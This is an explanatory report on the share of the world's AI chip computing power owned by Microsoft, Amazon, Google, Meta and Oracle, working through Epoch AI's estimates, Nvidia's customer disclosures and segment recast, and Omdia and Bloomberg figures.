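# How much of the world's AI chip stock the largest cloud companies own

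## What does it mean to own AI chips, and who are the hyperscalers?

Five American companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle, owned about 71% of the world's computing power in AI chips at the end of 2025, according to an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-center processor built for the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that make up most of AI's arithmetic. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Amazon designs its own, called Trainium. AI companies need these chips to train models and then to run them for users, which is called inference.

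None of the five companies publishes a full count of its chips, so Epoch AI calculates their share from chipmakers' sales, company statements and analysts' estimates. The percentage depends on which companies it counts as hyperscalers, how it defines "own", and how it adds up chips that differ in speed.

It also depends on which chips go into the total. Epoch AI counts data-center GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and the AI chips of the Chinese company Huawei. It leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, because those two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon do. Meta and Microsoft are both among the five, so if this omission matters at all, it makes the group's share look slightly too small.

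### The five companies

Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest fleets of data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists the American hyperscalers as Amazon, Google (short for its parent company, Alphabet), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. All except Meta are major cloud companies, which rent out computing power to other businesses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the world's three largest clouds.

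Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, differs from the other hyperscalers and is on the list because of its size. It built its data centers for its own use, and it uses its AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see and to train its AI models. In its ownership data, launched in April 2026, Epoch AI describes Meta as having no cloud division.

Meta may start renting out some of its AI computing capacity. Bloomberg reported on July 1, 2026 that the company was building a business to sell its spare capacity, though the plans could still change, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, confirmed about a week later that the company was exploring the idea (Dina, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). The New York Times then reported preliminary talks with Anthropic, the developer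 of the Claude models. The News International's *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026) gives the proposed terms as two years of access for more than $10 billion, paid monthly. It is unconfirmed whether Meta signed that deal or had any paying tenant by late 2026. Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026), which covered the company's third-quarter results in October, didn't mention a rental business. Renting out chips wouldn't change the ownership estimate, because Meta would still own them.

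Oracle, a business-software company that now rents out AI chips on a large scale, is only "sometimes" called a hyperscaler, while Epoch AI notes that people use the term for the other four companies. Epoch AI gives no reason, but its description of the companies suggests two. Oracle's cloud is not among the top three, and Oracle uses its AI chips mainly to serve cloud customers, whereas the other four all have divisions that develop large AI models. A reader should check whether a figure for "the hyperscalers" covers four companies or five before comparing it with another.

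Cloud companies called neoclouds are newer and smaller than the hyperscalers and mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, and there are dozens of others, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds are probably the most important owners of AI chips outside the hyperscalers. The rest of the world's AI chips belong to Chinese companies, businesses that want their own machines, scientific laboratories, and SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI along with its data centers.

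Some of these categories overlap. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. These made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. But companies seem to own most of these projects, so a cluster of chips can be both a sovereign project and part of a neocloud.

### From Nvidia to the user

For example, Nvidia may sell AI chips to a server maker, which assembles them into servers that end up in a Microsoft data center. Nvidia invoices the server maker and records the sale as revenue when it delivers the chips. The server maker is Nvidia's *direct customer* in this transaction.

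The server maker then sells the finished machine to Microsoft. Microsoft is Nvidia's *indirect customer*, because it gets Nvidia's chips through another company. Microsoft is also the *owner*. It installs the server, connects it to thousands of others, and rents the computing power to an AI developer such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI is the *user*, because it trains and runs its models on the machine without buying it.

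All three companies downstream of Nvidia could truthfully say they pay for its chips, but only Microsoft counts as the owner in the 71% estimate. When a developer uses a cloud company's computing power, Epoch AI assigns the chips to the cloud company.

The chain is sometimes shorter. A cloud company can buy directly from Nvidia, making it both the direct customer and the owner. Google develops its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom, without Nvidia, and Epoch AI estimates their number largely from Broadcom's revenue. The owner and user can also be part of the same corporation, as when Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trains a model on Google's TPUs. The distinction between owner and user still matters in that case. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) points out that a large part of Google's computing power is not available to DeepMind, because Google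 rents it to other firms or needs it for other products.

Hyperscalers also rent computing power from other companies. Meta has signed contracts to rent it from Google and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents some from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers, but the neoclouds still own the chips. SpaceX now rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In all these cases, a hyperscaler can use more chips than it owns, and a count of owned chips doesn't include the extra ones.

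Epoch AI wants to know which companies control the world's AI computing power, and it assigns ownership of chips informally, without strict legal or financial tests. A technology company may share ownership of a data center with outside investors through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle, which is a separate company created to hold a single project. Some of the data centers that xAI built have joint owners of this kind, and so will Meta's Hyperion data center, which was still under construction when Epoch AI described it. Epoch AI may still list all the chips in such a data center under the technology company's name. It also ignores debt, so a company that has pledged its chips as security for a loan still counts as their owner.

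Chips count toward their owner's total wherever they are located. American hyperscalers commonly build data centers abroad, and the chips inside them are still counted as the American company's. Chips that a Chinese company rents from a cloud outside China count toward the cloud owner's total.

### Stock and flow

A company's *stock* of chips is all the chips it holds on a given date, and its *flow* is what it buys during a quarter or a year. The 71% is a share of the stock, while most of what companies report to investors is flow.

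Meta's capital expenditure (capex), for example, which is its spending on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings, was $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, Gerut reports. This figure is a good indicator of how fast Meta is building, but a much weaker one of how many AI chips it has, because it includes buildings and other equipment and leaves out everything Meta bought before July.

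A company's share of the flow of new chips can also differ from its share of the stock. Suppose a company holds 50 of the world's 100 chips and then buys 80 of the next 100 sold. Its share of the flow is 80%, but its share of the stock is 130 out of 200, or 65%. Mistaking the first figure for the second would overstate its share of the stock by 15 percentage points, and the mistake is easy to make in a market growing this quickly.

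Epoch AI calculates the chip stock by summing quarterly additions since the start of 2022. It mostly dates these additions to when the chipmaker records revenue, which can be the day the chips reach a server maker, as in the Microsoft example. The server maker then has to build and deliver the machine, and the owner has to install it, which can take weeks or months. The stock excludes chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold.

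This leaves a sizable gap between the chips that companies have bought and the chips that are running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that by the end of 2025, roughly 20 million units had been sold worldwide, in the standard unit explained below, and about 16 million were in operation. The second figure is based on the assumption that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. If that is about right, a fifth of all the AI computing power sold by then was sold in the last three months of 2025.

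### Three ways to measure a share

Counting chips is the simplest way to measure a company's share, but it gives old and new chips equal weight, even though a new chip may do several times the work of an old one.

A second way is to count dollars spent. Companies disclose spending more regularly than anything else, so the data are good, but a dollar buys different amounts of computing depending on the chip and the seller. Capital expenditure (capex) figures also include spending on buildings.

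The third way, and the one behind the 71%, is to count computing power. This needs a common unit, and Epoch AI uses the *H100-equivalent*, often shortened to H100e. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia GPU that went on sale in 2022 and became the industry's usual point of reference. The conversion goes by each chip's rated speed:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

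These operations are calculations on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that suits much AI work. Epoch AI uses the "dense" rating, which assumes that the chip carries out every calculation, rather than the higher rating that some chips reach by skipping zeros. For chips that cannot handle 8-bit numbers, it uses their 16-bit speed.

Epoch AI gives the example of the TPUv7, a recent Google chip that can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The total for a mixed fleet is the sum of the H100-equivalents for each chip type. For example, half a million H100s and half a million TPUv7s make 0.5 + 1.15 = 1.65 million H100-equivalents.

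A rated speed is a maximum under ideal conditions, and a chip's actual usefulness depends on the job, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Still, the unit can combine Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Huawei chips in one total, which neither of the other measures does well.

Some companies describe their fleets by electrical power rather than chip count. CoreWeave had 850 megawatts of active data-center capacity, according to Epoch AI. Such figures help where chip counts are missing, and Epoch AI uses data-center capacity to estimate some of xAI's chips. But a data center draws roughly twice as much power as the AI chips inside it, because the rest of each server, the network and the cooling also need electricity.

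### Why the share matters

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. A developer without enough chips cannot train a large model, or cannot serve it to everyone who wants it. The companies that own the chips decide how much to rent out, to whom and at what price, which gives them influence over who can develop the most advanced AI.

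Several hyperscalers compete with the customers who rent their chips. Google supplies Anthropic with computing power while Google DeepMind builds rival models, and every chip that goes to one is unavailable to the other. Google and Meta also use AI chips to run their search, recommendation and advertising systems. Epoch AI finds it quite unclear whether the hyperscalers devote more of their computing power to cloud customers, their own AI laboratories or their other products.

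This influence is limited because an owner that has signed a long lease has given up much of its say over those chips until the lease ends, and because OpenAI and Anthropic both use several suppliers, including some outside the five. Developers can also own chips themselves. xAI owned most of the computing power it used even before SpaceX acquired it, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Any TPUs that Anthropic bought outright would count as Anthropic's, even though Google designed them, and not toward the five's share.

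## What do Nvidia's own accounts show about its largest buyers?

Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, so the five companies' share of the total depends heavily on how much of Nvidia's output they buy. Nvidia doesn't name its largest buyers. It publishes percentages for unnamed customers and revenue for broad groups of companies, so outsiders have to work out who the buyers are.

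Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January. Fiscal 2026 ran from January 27, 2025 to January 25, 2026, so it nearly matches calendar year 2025. Fiscal 2027 runs to the end of January 2027.

### The companies that Nvidia invoices

US accounting rules require a company to disclose each customer that brings in 10% or more of its revenue. Nvidia does this for its direct customers, without naming them. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its annual accounts, lists one such customer in fiscal 2024, with 13% of revenue, and three in fiscal 2025, with 12%, 11% and 11%. In fiscal 2026 there were two, with 22% and 14%.

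Nvidia (2026) reported that three direct customers accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of its revenue in the quarter ending in April 2026, more than half in total. For the first half of fiscal 2027, which ended in July, Nvidia (2026) reported shares of 16%, 15% and 13% for the three largest.

Nvidia's largest direct customers may or may not be hyperscalers, because Nvidia sells to distributors and server makers as well as to cloud companies and AI developers. A server maker that accounts for 16% of Nvidia's revenue might be building machines for Microsoft, for a neocloud such as CoreWeave, or for both.

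Nvidia's three large customers in the April 2026 quarter must all have been American. Nvidia sorts revenue by where the direct customer has its headquarters, and the smallest of the three bought about $13.1 billion (16% of $81.6 billion in revenue). Customers based in Taiwan, home to many of the biggest server makers, bought only $12.0 billion in total, and sales to China and to the rest of the world were smaller still. The three could be cloud companies buying for themselves or server makers such as Dell, and Nvidia's figures can't separate the two.

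A direct customer's share of Nvidia's revenue can change sharply from one quarter to the next. In the July 2026 quarter, only one direct customer reached 10%, with 16% of revenue. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) points out that the quarterly and half-year percentages don't establish which of the three large customers this was. However, it can't have been the largest direct customer in the April quarter, which had 21% of revenue. That customer would have bought $17.1 billion plus $15.4 billion, or 18% of the half-year's revenue, and no customer had more than 16% for the half-year. Its purchases must therefore have fallen from about $17 billion in the April quarter to less than $9.6 billion, or 10% of revenue, in the July quarter.

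Over the same three months, sales to Taiwanese customers more than doubled to $27.0 billion, while sales to American customers fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. My best guess is that large American buyers sent more of their orders through Taiwanese server makers. A hyperscaler is unlikely to have suddenly halved its purchases.

Nvidia estimates that buyers in the United States and Europe were the end customers for 76% of its data-center revenue from Taiwanese companies in fiscal 2026.

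Percentages for indirect customers, which get Nvidia's chips through another company, would be far more useful for working out ownership. Nvidia has no invoices for these purchases, so it estimates them from purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and "other sources", according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report for fiscal 2026. It concludes that some indirect customers each account for 10% or more of its revenue, but it doesn't disclose how many there are or how large they are. Their shares would also overlap with those of the direct customers. If Microsoft buys a server from Dell, the same chips count toward Dell's direct share and Microsoft's indirect one, so adding the two would count those chips twice.

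In the same report, Nvidia says that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting chips, which it does not own, from Nvidia's cloud customers. Nvidia does not name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in those words.

### Remarks about cloud companies, 2024 to early 2026

Nvidia told investors what share of its data-center revenue came from large cloud companies when it presented its results for most quarters from mid-2024 to early 2026. Epoch AI collected these remarks and worked out which companies each one probably covers.

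| Quarter ending | Group that Nvidia named | Share of data-center revenue | Companies it probably covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | Roughly 45% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | Just under 50% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
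| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2026 | Hyperscalers | Slightly over 50% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Meta |

The percentage hardly changes after 2024, but it comes to cover a different group of companies. Meta doesn't rent out cloud computing, so it presumably wasn't counted as a "cloud service provider" and was included only when Nvidia switched to "hyperscalers". For that quarter, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, confirmed that the figure covered the company's top five cloud and hyperscale customers. Epoch AI estimates that if four companies made up 50% in mid-2025, all five made up about 60%. "Slightly over 50%" for the five in January 2026 would then be a sizable fall, even though the two reported percentages are almost the same.

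Epoch AI also assumes that the remarks include chips bought through server makers. Nvidia sells so much hardware through intermediaries that hyperscalers' direct purchases alone could hardly make up half of its data-center revenue. Nvidia also makes these remarks to tell investors how diverse its customers are, and leaving out indirect purchases would make them badly misleading.

### The Hyperscale and ACIE figures

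In May 2026 Nvidia began reporting its data-center revenue in two parts. It defines the first, Hyperscale, as revenue from "the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies". The second, ACIE (AI clouds, industrial and enterprise), covers everything else, including neoclouds, government-backed projects and ordinary businesses.

The definition doesn't name any companies, but all five fit it, Meta as a consumer internet company and the others as public clouds. It also doesn't exclude large Chinese internet companies, so the Hyperscale category may be somewhat broader than the five.

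Three months later, Nvidia moved one unnamed company from ACIE to Hyperscale "due to a change in their business model" and recalculated the earlier quarters as if the company had always been in Hyperscale. Nvidia did not withdraw the old figures, so subtracting one series from the other gives the moved company's purchases in each quarter. The October 2026 figures come from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing.

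| Quarter ending | Data-center revenue ($ billion) | Hyperscale share before the recast | Hyperscale share after the recast | Moved company's implied purchases ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 22.6 | 47.4% | 48.4% | 0.2 |
| July 2024 | 26.3 | 40.4% | 51.1% | 2.8 |
| October 2024 | 30.8 | 43.5% | 50.8% | 2.2 |
| January 2025 | 35.6 | 53.7% | 56.1% | 0.9 |
| April 2025 | 39.1 | 45.0% | 56.9% | 4.7 |
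| July 2025 | 41.1 | 58.1% | 58.8% | 0.3 |
| October 2025 | 51.2 | 59.2% | 68.6% | 4.8 |
| January 2026 | 62.3 | 54.3% | 67.7% | 8.4 |
| April 2026 | 75.2 | 50.3% | 57.2% | 5.2 |
| July 2026 | 89.0 | not published | 54.7% | not published |
| October 2026 | 107.6 | not published | 55.9% | not published |

On either version, Hyperscale's share peaked in the October 2025 quarter and then fell because ACIE's revenue grew faster than its own. In the October 2026 quarter, ACIE revenue was $47.5 billion, almost three times what it was a year earlier, while Hyperscale revenue rose about 71% to $60.1 billion. In August 2026, Kress told investors to expect customers other than hyperscalers to make up roughly half of the data-center business (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). Nvidia notes that part of ACIE's growth comes from hyperscalers renting chips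 from neoclouds. Because the neoclouds own them, those chips belong under ACIE in a count of ownership.

Nvidia's earlier remarks don't match the older series in every quarter. Nvidia said large cloud providers made up just under 50% of data-center revenue in the April 2025 quarter. If that meant Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, then Hyperscale, which adds Meta, should have been above 50%, but it was 45.0%. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia counted at least one company as a large cloud provider in 2025 and then put it in ACIE in May 2026. The July 2024 quarter has the same problem, with 45% in the remark and 40.4% in the series. The two fit well in the January 2026 quarter, when Nvidia said "slightly over 50%" and the series shows 54.3%.

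### What moving one company did

The recast made a large difference for a change that involved a single customer. In fiscal 2026 Nvidia's data-center revenue was $193.7 billion. Before the recast, Hyperscale was $105.6 billion of that:

105.6 ÷ 193.7 = 54.5%

The moved company's purchases over the four quarters were $18.1 billion, which raised Hyperscale to $123.8 billion:

123.8 ÷ 193.7 = 63.9%

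Hyperscale's share rose by more than nine percentage points without any chips changing hands. Anyone comparing an article from June 2026 with one from September could mistake this for a surge in hyperscalers' buying.

The implied purchases also show that Nvidia sorts these sales by final buyer and not only by the customer it invoices. In the April 2025 quarter, the reclassified company accounted for $4.7 billion, or 10.6% of Nvidia's revenue. Only two direct customers exceeded 10% that quarter, at 16% and 14%, so the company must have received at least some of its chips through an intermediary.

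Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management thinks the company is SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SPCX Now Accounts for 5% of Nvidia Revenue* (2026) reports his reasoning that SpaceX now builds on the scale of Meta and Amazon, with 8 gigawatts of capacity due in 2027. This is an inference, since Nvidia hasn't identified the company. It fits the stated reason for the move, because xAI had built its data centers mainly for its own models, but SpaceX has started renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. The company's purchases also rose from $0.3 billion in one quarter to $4.8 billion in the next, as one might expect from a buyer that equips a few enormous sites at a time.

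Munster's percentages fit less well. He estimated that SpaceX accounted for about 5% of Nvidia's total revenue in the July 2026 quarter, up from about 3% in the April quarter. The recast implies that the moved company bought $5.2 billion in the April quarter, which is 6.3% of Nvidia's $81.6 billion revenue and more than double Munster's figure. His 5% for July would be about $4.8 billion, but there is no older series for that quarter to check it against. If his July estimate is right, the moved company's purchases fell slightly between the two quarters, whereas his estimates show a steep rise. Either his April estimate was too low or the company isn't SpaceX. A low April estimate seems more likely, given how well the change in business model fits SpaceX.

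If it is SpaceX, the recast makes Hyperscale a worse measure of the five companies, because SpaceX isn't one of them. The older 54.5% is then the better guide to their share of Nvidia's data-center sales in fiscal 2026, and it is close to Epoch AI's estimate of just over 55%, which was made before either series existed. For the July 2026 quarter, subtracting Munster's $4.8 billion lowers Hyperscale from 54.7% to about 49%.

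### From Nvidia's revenue to chips owned

Even a complete breakdown of Nvidia's revenue by customer wouldn't show exactly who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI notes that hyperscalers pay lower prices than the average customer, so their share of the chips is probably a little higher than their share of the spending. Also, about 16% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in fiscal 2026 came from networking equipment, which connects the chips but doesn't add to the computing power that H100-equivalents measure.

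The figures also measure annual sales, so the latest year's percentage doesn't show the share of the accumulated stock. Before the recast, Hyperscale's share was 46.7% in fiscal 2025 and 54.5% in fiscal 2026, or 51.6% over the two years combined.

Nvidia's accounts also leave out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, nearly all of which belonged to Google and Amazon at the end of 2025. Counting them raises the five companies' share well above an estimate based on Nvidia's sales alone, though including Huawei's chips, which go to Chinese buyers, lowers the share slightly.

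## How many chips does each company hold, and what share of the world total is that?

Nvidia doesn't publish separate figures for Microsoft or Meta, but the research firm Omdia published estimates for individual companies in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI later combined those estimates with other evidence to estimate how much AI computing power each company owns.

### Omdia's counts for 2023 and 2024

Omdia bases its figures on companies' published capital spending, server shipments and supply chain information, according to Today in the Markets' *Microsoft acquires twice as many Nvidia AI chips as tech rivals*, which reproduces a Financial Times article. Omdia's Nvidia figures for 2024 cover Hopper, the generation of GPUs that includes the H100. Few chips from Hopper's successor, Blackwell, reached customers before 2025.

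| Buyer | Nvidia H100s, 2023 | Nvidia Hoppers, 2024 | AMD MI300s, 2024 | Own chips deployed, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 150,000 | 485,000 | 96,000 | 200,000 |
| Meta | 150,000 | 224,000 | 173,000 | 1.5 million |
| Amazon | 50,000 | 196,000 | – | 1.3 million |
| Google | 50,000 | 169,000 | – | 1.5 million |
| Oracle | 50,000 | 125,000 | about 38,000 | – |
| Tencent | 50,000 | about 230,000 | – | – |
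| ByteDance | – | about 230,000 | – | – |
| xAI and Tesla | – | about 200,000 | – | – |

Maruccia, in *Server shipments for 2023 are down but revenue is growing*, describes the 2023 figure of 150,000 chips as what Microsoft and Meta each expected to receive by the end of that year. The 2023 figures can be mistaken for quarterly purchases because Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* reports them beside Nvidia's sales for a single quarter, and the six buyers' purchases happen to add up to half a million. Maruccia's description fits the later data better, because the Financial Times wrote that Microsoft's 2024 orders were more than triple its 2023 purchases, and the 2024 figure of 485,000 is 3.2 times 150,000. The Information, a technology news site, showed Omdia's 2023 breakdown to chip experts and AI practitioners, who called it "directionally accurate".

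In 2024, Microsoft bought more than twice as many of Nvidia's Hopper chips as any other company, according to estimates reported in Confino (2024), *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*. Nvidia declined to comment on the estimates. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and its Chinese rival Tencent came next by number of chips, slightly ahead of Meta. However, heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* notes that the two Chinese companies bought versions that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US export rules. By computing power, they would rank well below Meta.

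The Oracle figure of about 125,000 Nvidia GPUs is calculated from Omdia's estimate that Oracle received 163,000 GPUs, 23% of them made by AMD. The estimate appears in *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*, a forum post that reproduces an article from The Register. The xAI and Tesla figure comes from Data Center Dynamics.

Omdia estimates that Meta bought 224,000 Hoppers in 2024, but Meta said that January that it planned to buy about 340,000. Meta never confirmed whether it met that goal. It may have bought AMD chips in place of some of the Hoppers, since its Nvidia and AMD purchases together come to 397,000. Omdia may also have undercounted. Epoch AI points out that Omdia's total for Nvidia's 2024 sales is well below Epoch's own and may cover only part of the year.

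According to Omdia's figures, Meta deployed as many of its own custom chips in 2024 as Google did, but Epoch AI thinks Meta makes far fewer than Google.

### Total sales by chip type

In 2024, Epoch AI made an early estimate of ownership that covered only Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It left out Amazon's chips because it saw no public evidence that Amazon had deployed them on a large scale. Epoch AI's current data include Amazon's chips.

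The first step is to estimate how many chips of each type the chipmakers have sold. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data starts with revenue from computing hardware, splits it among chip models using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. Epoch AI puts the average price of an H100 or H200 at about $28,200 in 2024, so $10 billion of revenue from those two models would mean about 355,000 chips. Epoch AI uses the same approach for AMD.

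Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs by dividing Google's spending, which it infers from Broadcom's revenue, by an estimated price per chip. That price is the chip's estimated production cost plus Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon has disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it has, which makes its total easier to estimate. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts.

### The five companies' share of Nvidia's sales

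To divide Nvidia's chips among their owners, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data uses Nvidia's remarks that large cloud companies make up about half of its data-center revenue, then uses data from Bloomberg and Omdia for the individual companies.

Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025 at 19% for Microsoft, 9.3% for Meta, 7.5% for Amazon and 5.6% for Google. Their August 2024 estimates were nearly the same, except that Google was slightly ahead of Amazon.

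Omdia's estimates are numbers of chips, so Epoch AI has to convert them into shares of revenue. The five companies bought 1,199,000 Hoppers in 2024, and Microsoft's part of that was:

485,000 ÷ 1,199,000 = 40.5%

Epoch AI then assumes that the five together provided 45% of Nvidia's total revenue. Bloomberg's four companies add up to 41.4%, and the rest is an allowance for Oracle. Microsoft's share of Nvidia's revenue is then:

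40.5% × 45% = 18.2%

This is very close to Bloomberg's 19%. The match supports how both firms divide the purchases among the five companies, but not the group's total, because Epoch AI chose the 45% to agree with Bloomberg.

These are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes gaming chips that cloud companies have little use for. Epoch AI averages the two sets of estimates, then divides by 0.88 to get shares of data center revenue, because data centers provided about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024.

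| Company | Bloomberg, share of total revenue | Omdia, scaled to 45% of total revenue | Epoch AI, share of data-center revenue in 2024 | Epoch AI, share of data-center revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 8.4% | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 7.4% | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 6.3% | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | – | 4.7% | about 5% | 7–8% |

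### Adjusting the shares for 2025

Bloomberg's and Omdia's estimates don't cover all of 2025, when Nvidia's sales of computing power nearly tripled. Epoch AI uses the companies' capital spending to update the shares.

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue rose from 11% to about 13% in 2025. If the share had stayed at 11%, Meta's spending on Nvidia hardware would have grown more slowly than its capex. Epoch AI finds this unlikely because AI was presumably the reason Meta's capex was growing so fast. The same check gives no reason to change the estimate of Microsoft's share.

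Oracle spent about $35 billion on capex in the four quarters to November 2025, about half of Meta's $72 billion for the calendar year. That would suggest Oracle accounts for 6% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. But Oracle leases its data centers and spends most of its capex on the equipment inside them, so Epoch AI makes a larger upward adjustment, to 7–8%.

Epoch AI compares Oracle's estimated 7–8% share with the company's largest project, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. The campus had about 250,000 H100-equivalents by September 2025. The estimated share would mean Oracle bought just over 500,000 in the first three quarters of the year, so about half went to Abilene. That seems plausible, since OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer but not its only one.

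Capital spending is a weaker guide to Google's and Amazon's Nvidia purchases, because both companies spend heavily on their own chips and Amazon also builds warehouses. Epoch AI raises its estimates of both companies' shares because Nvidia's remarks imply that the large cloud companies bought a bigger part of its output in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI's summary gives about 9% for each, although the adjustments it describes seem to bring Amazon to about 11%. It considers a share of 5% or less unlikely for either company. Press reports in January 2025 said that each had ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell systems, which alone would be about 5% of Nvidia's data-center revenue for the year.

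Nvidia's remarks suggested that the five companies had a lower combined share in the quarter ending in January 2026, so Epoch AI reduces all five shares until they add up to 53%.

### From dollars to chips

Epoch AI then corrects for the hyperscalers' lower prices. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds do.

Let *d* be the discount and *h* the hyperscalers' share of the market. If other buyers pay a full price of 1, hyperscalers pay 1 − *d*, and the average price across all buyers is:

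h(1 − d) + (1 − h) = 1 − hd

Dividing the average price by the hyperscalers' price shows how many chips they get for each chip that the same money would buy at the average price:

(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With *h* = 0.5 and a discount *d* of 5%, this is 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03. With a 10% discount, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Epoch AI therefore raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3% to 6%. It applies their shares only to the chips Nvidia sells outside China, because American companies don't need the slower versions Nvidia sells in China.

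### Custom chips, AMD and the simulation

Among custom chips, Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium and Inferentia chips to Amazon. Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom by early 2026, but Epoch AI assumes that few or none had arrived by the end of 2025.

Estimates of who owns AMD's chips depend almost entirely on data from Omdia. Its count of 327,000 MI300X chips in 2024 covers only Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and a small cloud company called TensorWave. Meta bought about half of them, Microsoft about 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI doubts that Meta and Microsoft took 80% of the sales, so it treats their shares as high estimates. For 2025 it uses the same percentages with a wide margin of error, from 30% to 60% for Meta. Errors in these shares would matter much less than errors in the Nvidia shares, because AMD sells far fewer AI chips.

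Almost every input is uncertain, including the prices, the number of chips sold and each company's share. So Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, drawing these inputs at random from plausible ranges. The median result is its headline estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of its 90% interval.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is fairly clear which one owns more. For example, if Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, Microsoft and Meta probably both own more than estimated, and Microsoft still owns more than Meta.

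### Holdings at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. It starts the comparison in 2024 because its TPU data begin in 2023, and totals based on less than a year of purchases would be unstable.

The table below combines figures from Epoch AI and from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reports on the same data. Each percentage is a holding divided by the world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, and the last row is the remainder.

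| Owner | Holding (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 3.1–4.5 for its TPUs alone | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | – | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | – | 13% |
| Meta | about 2.25 | – | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 | – | 5% |
| Chinese companies | just over 1 | – | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 0.81–0.87 | 4% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 | – | 3% |
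| Everyone else | about 3.4 | – | 17% |

Network World gives figures without intervals for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, and Epoch AI's launch announcement gives an interval only for Google's TPUs. The other four companies' holdings are also uncertain. Oracle's is probably among the least certain of the five, since analysts have published little about its purchases.

Google leads because of its TPUs, which provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. The remaining million or so is much less than Microsoft's holding, which is mostly Nvidia chips. So Microsoft can be Nvidia's largest customer and still own less computing power than Google. Google's lead also looks fairly safe, because it would still have a little over 4 million H100-equivalents if its TPU total were at the low end of the estimated range.

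In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its chip sales data. It had concluded that Google moved to newer, faster models sooner than previously assumed. In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million to match what Amazon had disclosed.

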